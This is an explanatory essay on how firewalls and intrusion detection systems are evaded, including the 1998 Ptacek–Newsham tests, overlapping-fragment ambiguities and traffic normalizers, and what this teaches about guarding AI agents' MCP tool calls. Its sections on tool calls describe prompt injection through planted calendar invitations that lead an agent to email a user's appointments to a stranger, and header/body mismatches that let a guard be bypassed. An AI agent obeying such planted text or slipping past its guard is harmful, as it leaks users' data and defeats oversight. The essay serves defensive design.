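# What firewall and intrusion detection evasion teaches about filtering AI agents' tool calls

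## How network filters and tool-call filters work

A network filter is a device or program that inspects data on its way to a computer and passes it, blocks it or raises an alarm. The main kinds are the firewall, the intrusion detection system and the web application firewall. A newer kind of filter, the tool-call filter, inspects the actions of AI agents, which are programs that let a language model act through software tools. The model outputs a request to run a tool, and the filter checks the request before the tool runs. In both settings, the filter reads a message that another program, the endpoint, will interpret. Many problems arise because the filter and the endpoint are separate programs.

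### Packets, connections and requests

Computers on the internet exchange data in packets, small blocks that each carry a header with the addresses of the sender and the receiver. A packet too large for some link on the route travels in fragments, which the receiving machine puts back together. Most applications need to send more than one packet, so the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) sets up a connection between the two machines. They exchange a short handshake and then number the bytes they send, so that the receiver can put the bytes in order and ask again for any that were lost. A port number in each packet identifies the service that should receive the data. Web servers, for example, traditionally use port 80.

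The application's own protocol, which for the web is HTTP, runs inside the connection. An HTTP request starts with a method, such as GET or POST, and the path of a resource. It then has headers, which are short lines with a name and a value, and sometimes a body, such as the contents of a form. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), describes network communication as four layers, each of which wraps the data of the layer above. Filters differ mostly in how many of these layers they inspect.

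### What each filter reads

A firewall controls which traffic may pass between networks, or between a network and a single machine. The simplest kind, the packet filter, checks each packet's addresses, protocol, port and direction, but ignores its content. Its rules might admit packets from anywhere to port 80 of the web server and nothing else. More capable firewalls also keep a table of open connections. If an attacker forges a packet that appears to belong to an open connection, the firewall finds no matching entry in the table and drops it. Application firewalls also inspect the application data inside the packets. They can refuse an email with an executable attachment, or let users read from a file server but not write to it.

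A network intrusion detection system watches traffic for signs of attack and alerts an administrator. It has to reassemble conversations from their packets, because an attack may span several packets, and it compares the result with patterns of known attacks. Some systems also compare traffic with a profile of what is normal on that network. Products that can block attacks as well as report them are called intrusion prevention systems, though administrators can usually turn off the blocking and use them only for detection. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* dates from 2007. NIST retired a 2012 draft update because the comments on it no longer fit the technology or the threats.

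A web application firewall sits in front of a web server and reads whole HTTP requests, including the path, headers, form fields and body. A packet filter that allows traffic on port 80 lets through every web request to that port, harmful or not. The web application firewall must therefore distinguish a customer's search on a bookshop's site from an attempt to rewrite the shop's database.

### Lists, placement and failure

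A signature is a pattern that a filter treats as a sign of an attack, such as a file name that known malware uses. A set of signatures works as a denylist, which blocks whatever matches it and permits everything else. An allowlist permits only what it lists. NIST recommends that firewalls use allowlist logic and block all traffic that the policy does not expressly permit, because the organization does not need that traffic. This is feasible for addresses and ports, since a company can list the services it runs. It is much harder for the contents of a web form, because nobody can list in advance every sentence a customer might type. Filters that read content therefore rely on denylists, which miss any attack their writers did not anticipate. Broader patterns catch more attacks but also block more honest customers.

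A filter's placement also affects whether it can block traffic. A passive filter receives a copy of the traffic while the original travels on to its destination. It cannot slow the network down, but it cannot reliably stop an attack. Some passive systems send both machines a message that ends the connection, but the message often arrives after the attack does. An inline filter sits in the path, so all traffic must go through it. It can block traffic, but it adds some delay and another component that can fail.

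When a filter crashes, runs out of capacity or receives something it cannot read, it can fail open (let the input through) or fail closed (block it). A passive sensor can only fail open. Designers of inline filters can choose either, and they do not always choose to fail closed. For example, some firewalls act as proxies, which end the sender's connection, decrypt the traffic, inspect it and open a second connection to the server. According to NIST, these proxies pass data they cannot decrypt straight to the application. However, if a filter fails closed, anyone who can overload it can also take down the service behind it.

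### One tool call from start to finish

A tool call is a structured request from a language model to run a named function with given arguments. Models usually write it in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format made of named fields and their values. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's developer kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold increase within the year.

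Suppose a user asks an assistant what is on the calendar for Tuesday. The assistant's software, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls the client, has already fetched a list of tools from a tool server. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the arguments, and the model reads all of this as part of its input. The model selects a tool, and the client sends a message like the one below, which follows the format in MCP's *Tools* (2026) but omits some version metadata.

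```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_events",
    "arguments": {
      "calendar": "work",
      "date": "2026-12-08"
    }
  }
}
```

So far the model has only produced text, and nothing has accessed the calendar. Other programs carry out the tool call. If the tool server runs on another machine, the client sends the JSON in the body of an HTTP POST request. That request may first reach a gateway, a shared server that routes requests, limits their rate and sometimes applies rules.

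Until recently, a gateway had to parse the whole body to find out which tool a request was for. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026) gives this as a reason why web application firewalls could not apply policies to MCP traffic. Starting with the July 28, 2026 version of the protocol, the client must copy the method and the tool's name into HTTP headers. The gateway in the example can read `Mcp-Name: list_events` without parsing the body. The headers include the date only if the tool's author has marked that argument for copying.

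The two copies of a tool's name can differ, so a gateway might approve a harmless tool named in the header while the server runs another one named in the body. Model Context Protocol (2026) therefore requires every server that processes the body to reject a request if the copies differ. A gateway that reads only headers depends on the server behind it to make this comparison, so the standard advises gateways that enforce policy on the copied headers to reject requests that declare an older protocol version or none.

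The call then goes to the guard, which is any component that decides whether a tool call may run. It can be a rule engine, a classifier, the gateway itself or a person who clicks "allow". In this example, a rule engine parses the JSON, finds `list_events` on its allowlist of read-only tools, confirms that the calendar belongs to the user and lets the call pass. A call that deletes an event would go to the user for approval. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves most of this design open. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that clients show the arguments before sending them, but it does not strictly require either.

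The executor is the component that carries out the tool call. Some products confine it in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what a program can reach. In this example the executor is the tool server, which turns the request into a query to the calendar service and receives two appointments. The server returns a JSON result with the appointments as text and a field that marks the call as error-free. The client adds the text to the model's input, and the model writes its answer to the user. By this point the guard, the tool server and the calendar service have each interpreted the date string separately.

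### Who can influence the call

The user has the most obvious influence on an agent's tool calls, and may ask for something harmful or word a request carelessly. But the model also reads text by other people, such as web pages, emails and the titles of calendar invitations, which any stranger can send. Prompt injection is text in such material that leads the agent to follow instructions from someone other than the user. The model processes that text together with the user's request and has no reliable way to distinguish the user's authority from the stranger's, so an invitation returned by a harmless calendar lookup can influence the next call.

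Whoever runs a tool server writes the tool names and descriptions that the model chooses from, and all the results. The server can also attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so a guard should not approve a call just because the annotations describe the tool as harmless. If two servers each offer a tool called `search` and a client combines them without adding a prefix, it is also unclear which tool the guard's rule for `search` covers.

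Intermediaries such as gateways, proxies and load balancers also handle the request on its way, and any that handles it unencrypted could alter it.

These parties differ in how directly they control what the filter inspects. An attacker on a network writes the bytes that the filter inspects. Someone who plants text in an invitation can only steer the model, which writes the JSON, so tricks that depend on an exact sequence of bytes are probably less reliable for that person. A compromised intermediary does not have this limitation.

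### Misreading the input and having the wrong policy

Each of these filters passes an input based on a prediction that the endpoint will do something harmless with it. If the endpoint does something harmful instead, the filter has failed, even though it ran as its designers intended.

*Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) traces the wrong predictions of passive network monitors to three causes. The monitor's analysis of a protocol may be incomplete. Even a complete analysis may not match the endpoint's behavior, because specifications are vague about rare cases and different systems handle them differently. The monitor may also be unable to determine whether a packet will reach the endpoint. More careful programming can in principle fix the first problem but not the other two, because the monitor lacks the necessary information, which an attacker may be able to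 discover by probing the endpoint. NIST reports a related difficulty with proxies placed in front of a server. Such a proxy must mimic the server's capabilities, which becomes nearly impossible when the server has many features, and by 2009 organizations had largely stopped using these proxies.

A parser is the part of a program that turns raw input into structured data, and a parser differential occurs when two programs interpret the same bytes differently. For example, suppose the policy lets the assistant see only December appointments, and a call gives the date as 12/08/2026. A guard that uses American conventions reads this as December 8 and allows the call, but a calendar service that uses European conventions returns the appointments for August 12. This can happen even though neither program has a bug. If both accept only dates with the year first, as in the JSON above, the difference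 disappears.

A filter can also parse an input correctly and still let harm through because its policy permits the action. For example, a planted invitation might lead the agent to email the week's appointments to a stranger when the filter's rules allow email to any address. The filter identifies the recipient and text correctly, and the mail server handles the message as the filter predicted. Preventing this requires changing the rule, since a better parser would make no difference.

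These failures can be told apart by applying the filter's rules again, this time to the endpoint's own reading of the input. If the rules now block the input, the filter had misread it. If they still pass it, the policy was at fault. For example, a filter might have a signature for a malicious file called `invoice.exe`. An attacker who renames the file `invoice2.exe` exploits a gap in the policy, because the filter reads the new name correctly but has no signature for it. An attacker who keeps the name but writes it in an encoding that the server decodes and the filter does not is exploiting a misreading. NIST's example of chat traffic on port 80 is a policy failure by this test, because the packet filter reads the port correctly, but whoever wrote the rule allowed all traffic on port 80 when they meant to allow only web traffic.

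Engineers can often fix a misreading by changing how programs interpret input, without knowing what any particular user wants. But whether an assistant may email a calendar to an outside address depends on whose calendar it is and why the user asked.

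## The 1998 tests of four intrusion detection systems

Ptacek and Newsham, two researchers at the security company Secure Networks, tested whether an attacker could make four commercial intrusion detection systems misread a well-known attack. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998) reported that all four could miss it. At about the same time, Vern Paxson of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described several of the same weaknesses in a paper on a monitor called Bro, now called Zeek.

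### Two claims about passive monitors

Ptacek and Newsham argued that a passive monitor cannot determine from the traffic it copies what the receiving machine will do with it. That depends partly on the receiving machine's software. For example, packets carry a checksum, a number calculated from their contents that lets the receiver detect damage. Most operating systems discard a packet with a wrong checksum, but some older ones might accept it.

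The monitor also lacks information about the route. Each packet carries a counter, the time to live (TTL), which every router reduces by one. When the counter reaches zero, the router discards the packet. If the monitor is closer to the sender than the endpoint is, a packet can pass the monitor and expire before reaching the endpoint. Even a monitor with a full map of the network and a list of every operating system on it could be wrong, because a machine that has run out of memory drops packets it would normally accept.

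They also claimed that an attacker who crashes or overloads a passive monitor can then attack the machines it watches without being noticed, because a passive monitor can only fail open. The monitor is also easier to overload than those machines, because it has to track all of their connections while each machine tracks only its own.

### Insertion, evasion and denial of service

The paper divides attacks on monitors into three classes. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the endpoint rejects. Suppose a monitor has a signature for the word WINNER. The sender transmits the word one letter per packet and adds an X in a packet that only the monitor accepts. The monitor reads WINXNER and finds no match, while the endpoint reads WINNER.

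In an evasion attack, the endpoint accepts a packet that the monitor rejects. If one N travels in such a packet, the monitor reads WINER, and again the signature does not match. (This is a narrower meaning than the usual one, in which evasion is any way past a filter.)

Insertion works when the monitor is less strict than the endpoint, and evasion works when the monitor is stricter. To prevent both, a designer has to make the monitor exactly as strict as each machine it watches, rather than stricter or more lenient for all of them.

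A denial-of-service attack uses up the monitor's processing time, memory, disk space or network capacity. For example, a monitor has to store the fragments of a packet until it has all of them, so an attacker can fill its memory with fragments of packets that will never be complete. Attackers could also exploit the ability of several of the products to respond to an attack by having a router block its source. Anyone can forge the source address of a packet, so an attacker could send fake attacks that appear to come from an important server and have the product cut that server off.

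### How overlapping pieces produce two messages

Each IP fragment carries an offset, which gives its position in the original packet, and a flag that shows whether more fragments follow. The receiver stores the fragments until it has them all and then joins them by offset. One level up, TCP similarly divides data into segments, each with a sequence number that gives the position of its first byte. Packets can take different routes or get lost, so fragments and segments may arrive out of order or more than once.

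Pieces can also overlap, so that two of them contain data for the same position. The data is usually identical because the sender has repeated something, but an attacker can make it differ. In the example below, the receiver is still waiting for an earlier part of the message, so it has to hold both pieces before it passes anything on.

```
Position               1 2 3 4 5 6
Piece that came first  W I N T
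Piece that came later        N E R

Keep the older data    W I N T E R
Keep the newer data    W I N N E R
```

Both pieces supply a letter for position 4. A receiver that keeps the older data gets WINTER, and a receiver that keeps the newer data gets WINNER. (Offsets in IP fragments count in units of eight bytes, so only TCP segments can overlap by a single letter like this.)

Both rules are in use. Aubard, Mazel and colleagues note in *Overlapping data in network protocols* (2025) that the standards for TCP and for version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) allow overlaps without specifying which data to keep. In their tests, when TCP segments overlapped in this way, Windows 10 and 11 kept the older data and Solaris 11 kept the newer. A monitor that applied the Windows rule to traffic for a Solaris machine would read WINTER and miss a signature for WINNER, even if neither program had a bug.

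In 1998, Ptacek and Newsham found that operating systems already differed in how they handled overlapping data. Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while Linux, HP-UX and Irix kept the newer data in some arrangements. Solaris 2.6 always kept the older data in IP fragments but sometimes kept the newer data in TCP segments, so a monitor needed two rules for that system.

Watching the endpoint's replies does not show which data it kept either. A machine that receives TCP data sends back an acknowledgment, but this only confirms how much of the stream it has received. If two segments contain different data for the same position, the acknowledgment is the same whichever one the machine kept.

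A monitor can at least detect that two pieces conflict. In *Re: Important Comments re: INtrusion Detection*, a message to a mailing list for firewall specialists, Ptacek (1998) maintained that normal network software never produces overlapping fragments with inconsistent data. Another subscriber objected that fragments could overlap when packets took routes with different size limits, and Ptacek asked how that could make their data differ. If Ptacek was right, an alarm for every conflict would rarely be false. The administrator would learn from it that someone was probably attacking a machine, but not what the attack was.

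### How the products performed

The test network consisted of the product under test, a target, and a machine that sent the packets. The target ran the FreeBSD 2.2 operating system and a small program that printed whatever data it received. In every test, the sender transmitted a request for `phf`, a web server script with a known security hole. All four products had a signature for this request.

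Two of the 27 tests were baselines that sent the request in an ordinary way, and all four products raised an alarm. The other 25 changed how the request was delivered. A correct monitor should have raised an alarm if the target received the complete request and stayed silent if the target discarded it.

Three of the products were finished intrusion detection systems: RealSecure from Internet Security Systems (ISS), NetRanger from WheelGroup, and SessionWall-3 from AbirNet. The fourth, NFR from Network Flight Recorder, was a programmable monitoring engine that customers could use to build one. NetRanger was sold only with expensive hardware, so the researchers tested it over the internet at an organization that already used it, and they could not run every test on it. The table gives the main results.

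| How the request was sent | Correct result | RealSecure | NetRanger | SessionWall-3 | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In IP fragments (seven tests) | Alarm | None | None (six tests run) | None | None |
| In TCP segments, one out of order | Alarm | None | None | None | Alarm |
| In TCP segments, random order | Alarm | None | Not run | None | None |
| Inside the packet that opens the connection | Alarm | Alarm | None | None | Alarm |
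| With wrong IP checksums | None | Alarm | None | None | Alarm |
| With wrong TCP checksums | None | Alarm | Alarm | None | Alarm |
| Without the required acknowledgment flag | None | Alarm | Not run | None | Alarm |

No product detected the request in any of the fragment tests. The simplest of these tests sent the request in small fragments, in the right order and with no overlap. Three products could not reassemble fragments at all. A separate test with a different protocol confirmed that NFR could, but it could not search for patterns in a TCP connection whose packets had been fragmented. An attacker could therefore hide from any of the four products by fragmenting every packet.

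The TCP results were nearly as bad. Three of the four products missed the request when a single segment arrived out of order, which happens regularly in ordinary traffic.

The last three rows of the table are insertion tests. The target discarded the data in these tests, so any alarm meant that the monitor had wrongly accepted it. SessionWall-3, the strictest of the four products, passed all three but was still vulnerable to insertion. It accepted fake connection-opening packets that the target ignored in the middle of a conversation, and then lost track of the real data.

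The paper's web version gives conflicting results for overlapping TCP segments. According to its text, RealSecure missed every attack that involved duplicate segments, and SessionWall-3 and NFR joined overlapping segments differently from the target. But its results table shows all four products detecting the attack in these tests. None of the 27 tests was a denial-of-service attack, so the paper supports its case for that class with argument alone.

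The fragment tests are also weak evidence of ambiguity. One of them used overlapping fragments, but products that missed even the simplest fragments were bound to miss these too. The tests are strong evidence of basic bugs. The comparison of operating systems is better evidence of ambiguity because it showed that real endpoints interpreted the same packets differently.

### What vendors and users replied

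Secure Networks Inc.'s *SNI-24* (1998) announced the findings on February 9. Ptacek, posting as tqbf (1998), published a clarification four days later, *Important Comments re: Intrusion Detection*, after conversations with vendors that Ptacek called disturbing. Ptacek wrote that the bugs found in the tests came from a lack of software testing, and that vendors could fix some of them, such as the missing fragment reassembly. Ptacek did not expect vendors to fix the ambiguities, and wrote that a passive monitor might well detect that someone was attacking a network but could not reliably identify most specific attacks without a second source of information.

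At least one vendor's representative was more optimistic. Cardon (1998), in *Re: Important Comments re: INtrusion Detection*, understood the representative to mean that a product could simply check for every possible endpoint behavior. Cardon thought this would not work, because the behaviors can occur in any combination and the monitor would have to consider all the combinations before it could start looking for signatures. The extra work would make the monitor more complex, more expensive and easier to overload.

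Jones (1998), a security engineer at the internet provider CompuServe who used one of the products, thought the criticism went too far. *Re: INtrusion Detection* accepts that the flaws were serious but says the systems still added some value. Jones had used the product to identify connections that delivered more than 9.4 million spam messages in five days. This is compatible with the test results. Most senders of unwanted traffic don't try to confuse a monitor, so it may still catch them even if a skilled attacker could evade it.

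Vendors took some time to fix even the basic bugs. In October 1999, Song reported in *Re: Fragmentation Question* that several products had recently added some reassembly, and suspected that the release of fragrouter, a public tool for testing such evasions, was part of the reason. In 2000, more than two years after the original paper, ISS X-Force promised in *X-Force Response to ISS RealSecure's ability to address modified* that the next version of RealSecure would have completely re-engineered fragment reassembly.

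### Later product tests

The 1998 attacks later became a standard part of product tests for intrusion prevention systems, according to *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly*, by Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi. The usual defense was to reassemble the traffic and rewrite it in a consistent form. This was hard to scale beyond 10 gigabits per second because systems had to keep track of a million connections at once.

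Testers kept finding ways to evade intrusion detection systems. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2012), in *Evasion Techniques*, surveyed five common techniques and examined whether they could evade the systems of the time. The five still included denial of service, splitting data into small packets and inserting duplicate data. Dyrmose (2013), in *Beating the IPS*, changed the headers, content and flow of a well-known attack and got it past widely used products from major vendors, gaining control of a command line on the target. Pannu (2019), in *Systematic approach towards Analysis and Mitigation of Advanced Evasion Techniques*, concluded that commercial systems were still vulnerable to most of the techniques from 1998.

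Some of the larger numbers from this period deserve more caution. Computer Weekly's *New batch of IDS, IPS evasion techniques are hitting their targets* reported that the Finnish company Stonesoft had found 163 new evasion techniques that worked against most intrusion detection and prevention systems. Stonesoft sold intrusion prevention systems, so it had a commercial interest in its competitors' weaknesses.

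The most thorough recent test of overlapping data is a 2025 study by Aubard and colleagues. They tested three widely used monitors, Snort, Suricata and Zeek, against recent versions of four families of operating system: Windows, Linux, Solaris, and BSD (FreeBSD and OpenBSD). Two pieces of data can overlap in nine ways, so each protocol has 36 cases across the four families. The table shows in how many of them the monitor and the endpoint disagreed.

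| Monitor | IPv4 fragments | IPv6 fragments | TCP segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snort | 4 of 36 | 6 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Suricata | 8 of 36 | 9 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Zeek | 9 of 36 | 28 of 36 | 11 of 36 |

Snort and Suricata did better because administrators can configure them with the reassembly rule each machine uses. Zeek applies one rule to every machine, though it can raise an alarm when data overlaps. The rules in Snort and Suricata come from tests published in 2005 and 2007, and Windows and Linux have since changed how they handle IPv4 fragments.

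Not every disagreement lets an attacker hide something. In many of the fragment cases, the monitor accepted data that the endpoint ignored, which an attacker could use to cause false alarms or exploit a bug in the monitor. Aubard and colleagues call this insertion. They found no fragment overlap that would hide an attack from Snort on any system they tested, but they found one TCP overlap that would hide an attack on a Solaris machine from both Snort and Suricata. The attacker must also work out which operating system the target runs, and the hidden data generally must be unencrypted, which rules out most of today's web traffic.

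### Bugs and ambiguities

Many of the 1998 failures were bugs that a vendor could fix without information about the endpoint. A monitor can calculate a checksum from the packet alone and sort out-of-order segments by their sequence numbers. New bugs of this kind still appear. In a second study, *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025), Aubard, Mazel and colleagues found eight reassembly errors in Snort, Suricata, OpenBSD and two smaller network programs. OpenBSD's developers fixed the two errors in their system, and the most serious one in Suricata now has a patch.

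Even a monitor with no bugs faces ambiguity, because packets alone don't determine how an endpoint will handle them. The monitor needs the endpoint's operating system to predict how it will join overlapping data, and a map of the network to predict whether a packet will expire on the way. Other cases depend on the endpoint's settings, such as whether it rejects packets whose sender has specified their route. An administrator can supply much of this information in advance, but not when a machine will run out of memory. Another option is to place a device in the path that removes the ambiguity before the traffic arrives.

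Even the information about operating systems is harder to collect than it seems. Snort and Suricata apply rules for two overlapping pieces to longer sequences as well. The second study by Aubard and colleagues tested all 409 possible arrangements of three pieces and found 15 different behaviors among 23 implementations. The rules for two pieces reliably predicted the results for three in only 25 of 61 cases, where each case was one implementation's handling of one protocol. This supports Cardon's 1998 warning that combinations of behaviors would be the real difficulty.

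Standards bodies can try to remove ambiguities from a protocol. Since 2017, the standard for IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, has banned overlapping fragments, and a receiver should discard all of a packet's fragments if any overlap. But every family of operating systems that Aubard and colleagues tested still joined some overlapping IPv6 fragments, so a monitor that followed the standard would miss data that the endpoint accepted.

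## The traffic normalizer of 2001 and its alternatives

A traffic normalizer is a device in the path of incoming traffic that rewrites packets so that the monitor behind it and the endpoint can interpret them in only one way. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich proposed such a device in *Network Intrusion Detection* and tested a prototype. Another research group developed the same basic idea at about the same time and called it a protocol scrubber. Handley and colleagues went further by searching for ambiguities systematically and working out what drawbacks each rewrite would have for the endpoints.

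### How rewriting removes an ambiguity

Handley and colleagues blamed misreadings on incomplete analysis by the monitor, differences between endpoints, and an unknown network layout. One of their examples combines the last two causes. An attacker sends a machine eight packets with one letter each, two for every position in a four-letter word. An earlier part of the message is missing, so the machine has to hold the letters until that part arrives.

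```
Position                 1 2 3 4
First letter to come     n o c t
Second letter to come    r i o e
```

The attacker has set the time to live so that the packets carrying n, i, c and e expire before they reach the machine. The machine therefore receives "root", the name of the administrator's account on Unix systems. A monitor near the sender captures all eight letters, but it cannot determine which four the machine will use without a map of the network and the machine's rule for overlapping data.

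A normalizer needs neither, because it stores the first letter it receives for each position and overwrites any later letter that differs. The monitor and the machine therefore both read "noct".

Handley and colleagues argued that simply raising an alarm whenever two pieces of data conflict would often produce false alarms, because ordinary traffic contains a fair amount of what Paxson called "crud", which is strange but harmless. Their examples of crud include overlapping fragments with inconsistent data, although Ptacek had maintained in 1998 that normal software never produces these.

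### Going through the header field by field

Handley and colleagues looked for the ambiguities by examining each field of a packet's header in turn. They asked what values the field could hold, how an attacker might exploit them, what a normalizer could do about it, and how that would affect legitimate traffic.

Many fields were easy to normalize. For example, the IPv4 header gives the packet's total length. If the packet that arrives has a different length, some machines may use the stated length, some may use the actual length, and some may discard the packet. The normalizer discards packets that are shorter than the stated length and trims those that are longer. This doesn't harm honest senders, because the packets were malformed anyway.

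Another bit in the header must be zero, and machines differ in whether they accept a packet that breaks this rule. The normalizer clears the bit and lets the packet through. If a future standard gave the bit a meaning, connections that used it would still work, but without the new feature.

The researchers also normalized some fields without a specific attack in mind, such as the padding at the end of the header. They reasoned that removing the freedom to vary these fields could prevent attacks they had overlooked.

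The search produced 73 normalizations: 24 for IP, 38 for TCP, and 11 for two simpler protocols, UDP and ICMP. The prototype implemented 54 of them. Handley and colleagues did not try to normalize application data such as HTTP requests, because a monitor cannot track the state of every application.

Even within TCP, there was one ambiguity the 2001 normalizer could not remove. A sender can mark a byte as urgent, and a setting in the receiving application determines whether that byte stays in the ordinary data. If someone sends "robot" and marks the b, one application reads "robot" and another reads "root". Both readings are correct, so a normalizer has no basis for choosing between them.

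### Two normalizations and their costs

Rewriting a packet's time to live can harm honest users. An administrator configures the normalizer with a number larger than the longest path inside the site, say 10. When a packet arrives with a time to live of 3, the normalizer raises it to 10 and sends it on. The packet can no longer expire between the monitor and the endpoint, so an attacker cannot use expiry to show them different data.

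However, the time to live exists to stop packets from circulating forever. If a routing mistake sends packets in a loop that passes through the normalizer, each pass restores the counter, and the packets can use up the bandwidth. The rewrite also breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that finds the routers on a path by sending packets designed to expire at each one. Some programs that search for the nearest copy of a service by gradually raising the time to live would also treat every machine on the site as equally close.

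With fragments, by contrast, the burden falls on the normalizer rather than the endpoints. The normalizer holds incoming fragments until it has the whole packet, resolves any overlaps by its own rule, and forwards the result. If the packet is too large for the internal network, the normalizer divides it again, this time without overlaps. Any router may legitimately reassemble packets, so the endpoints lose nothing in normal operation. But the normalizer has to store fragments of packets that an attacker may never complete. Handley and colleagues limited the memory for fragments and discarded the oldest when it filled up. This is acceptable because the Internet Protocol doesn't guarantee delivery, so software already has to handle an occasional lost packet.

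Each site has to decide which of these drawbacks to accept. Handley and colleagues made most normalizations optional, but worried that administrators would undervalue the protocols' original behavior and give it up for short-term convenience.

### How fast the prototype ran

The prototype, norm, was a program of about 4,800 lines. *Network Intrusion Detection* gives its speed as about 100,000 packets a second. In the test, norm loaded 100,000 recorded packets into memory, normalized them and wrote the results to another area of memory. The packets came from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's internet connection, and 88% of them were TCP. The test ran on a PC that cost less than $1,000 and had a 1.1 GHz processor. The table shows how the speed depended on the traffic.

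| Test | Packets per second |
|---|---|
| Copying the packets without checking them | 727,270 |
| All checks, with the TCP headers replaced by UDP headers | 378,000 |
| All checks, on the original recording | 101,000 |
| All checks, with every TCP packet duplicated | 60,220 |
| Packets cut into tiny fragments and shuffled over a range of 2,000 | 4,829 after reassembly |

The 101,000 packets amounted to 397 megabits a second. Handley and colleagues concluded that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a connection of 100 megabits a second in each direction. This was an extrapolation, because the timing left out receiving packets from a network card and sending them out again. They supported it by citing another group's software router, which forwarded 333,000 small packets a second on a slower processor.

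The last row is the most relevant to an attack. The normalizer processed about 95% fewer whole packets per second, though it still handled almost 145,000 fragments a second. A heavy enough flood of fragments would force it to drop some.

### Restarts, memory and attacks on the normalizer

A normalizer has to restart occasionally, for example after an update. It then receives traffic from connections that opened before the restart, with no record of what the two machines agreed on. The protocol scrubber cut these connections off. If a normalizer instead accepted them all, an attacker could fill its memory by sending packets from connections that never existed.

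Handley and colleagues found a way to use the internal machine's response to determine whether a connection exists. When a packet from outside belongs to no connection on record, the normalizer removes its data and lowers its sequence number by one, turning it into a keep-alive, a message that tests whether a connection is still open. The normalizer forwards the message and stores nothing. If the connection exists, the internal machine acknowledges the message, and the normalizer creates a record when it receives the reply. Otherwise the machine rejects the message or does not reply. The removed data is not lost, because TCP senders repeat anything the receiver has not acknowledged.

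This does not recover everything. When two machines open a connection, they can agree on a factor by which to multiply the stated size of the receiver's buffer. They never repeat the factor, and a normalizer without it cannot always determine which data the receiver will accept. Handley and colleagues knew of no fully reliable way to infer it. A site could save the normalizer's records to permanent storage or remove the scaling option from every new connection, which would slow down fast connections over long distances. An attacker could exploit this weakness by opening a connection and waiting for the normalizer to restart.

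A normalizer must delete old connection records to avoid running out of memory, but if it deletes a record too early, it cannot interpret later traffic on that connection. Either machine can end a connection abruptly by sending a reset, but the reset may get lost on the way. The prototype therefore follows each reset with a keep-alive and deletes the record only when the receiver answers with its own reset.

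Attackers can also flood the normalizer with connection requests. When its memory use rises sharply, it creates a record for a new TCP connection only after an internal machine replies. Overloading its processor only delays traffic and does not let ambiguous packets through. In this respect it is safer than a passive monitor, though an attacker may still be able to make it drop legitimate connections.

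A normalizer can also have its own bugs. OpenBSD's firewall, pf, reassembles overlapping fragments the way Handley and colleagues recommended. In 2018, its developers changed how it checks whether a packet is complete, to protect it against denial-of-service attacks. Aubard and colleagues later found that OpenBSD sometimes answered before the final fragment had been processed, so the reassembled packet was too short. They traced the error to the 2018 change.

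### Imitating each endpoint

A site can give the monitor enough information to interpret traffic as each endpoint would, instead of rewriting the traffic. In 2003, Umesh Shankar and Vern Paxson proposed a way to collect this information called active mapping. A separate program sends test packets to each machine on the site and builds a profile of it, including its distance from the monitor and how it handles overlapping data. The monitor looks up the profile for each packet's destination. Traceroute continues to work, and no device in the path has to delay packets.

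The configurable reassembly rules in Snort and Suricata are a version of this approach, often called target-based reassembly. An administrator assigns a rule to each internet address. Paxson (2007) wrote in a mailing list message, *Re: Preventing layer 3/4 evasions*, that he understood Snort's maker, Sourcefire, to have a companion product that did the profiling. He still leaned toward normalization and warned that profiles go out of date as machines change.

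Recent measurements support that warning. In their second study, Aubard and colleagues compared operating system versions from the past ten years and found that five of six families had changed how they reassembled at least one protocol. Versions 8 and 9 of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, handled only 44% of the IPv4 test cases the same way. Snort's default rule for fragments imitates an older Linux and differed from current Debian in 66% of the IPv4 cases.

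The default matters because many sites may never change it. A large network can have hundreds of machines, their addresses may change, and several operating systems can share one address. Aubard and colleagues suggest identifying the operating systems automatically and assigning rules to individual connections rather than addresses. This would reduce administrators' work, but someone would still have to retest each new operating system version.

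Correct settings help a great deal with TCP, whose rules have changed less, but they don't prevent every error. For Windows 11, Debian 12 and OpenBSD 7.6, the matching rules were right for every pair of segments. Snort also made no errors with three segments on Windows, but in every other combination of tool and operating system, Snort and Suricata got between 12 and 42 of the 409 three-segment arrangements wrong.

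Aubard and colleagues traced some of these disagreements to a way of saving memory. Suppose two segments are adjacent, and a third starts at the same byte as the second but extends further. If Linux compared only the second and third, it would keep the newer data. But it appears to merge the first two before the third arrives, so the third overlaps the end of one longer segment, and in that case Linux keeps the older data. A monitor that copied the rules for pairs of segments exactly would still get this case wrong.

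They advise applying the rules to pairs and raising an alarm when more than two pieces overlap. Crud could set off false alarms, and it is unclear how many, because the last study they know of that examined such overlaps in real traffic dates from 2008. They would also like operating systems to adopt one common rule, which would gradually remove the ambiguity as people upgraded.

Normalization still attracts interest. *Lost in Reassembly*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, tested Suricata with 720 sequences of overlapping fragments in a simulated 5G network. Suricata's alerts did not always match the data that the receiving machine reassembled, and the thesis proposes targeted normalization as one remedy.

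### Analyzing every reading in parallel

A monitor that cannot determine how an endpoint will read a packet could analyze every possible reading. *Network Intrusion Detection* calls this bifurcating analysis, and gives the example of a login over Telnet, an old protocol for remote access. Some systems use Backspace to erase a character, and others use Delete. The monitor needs to keep only two versions of the text, however long the login takes, and it checks both for attacks.

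The eight-packet example is much harder because two possible letters at each of four positions give the monitor 16 words to consider. With 20 positions, an attacker could create more than a million possible words using only 40 small packets. This is why Paxson called parallel analysis "fundamentally limited" in 2007. Harmless crud could cause the same growth by accident.

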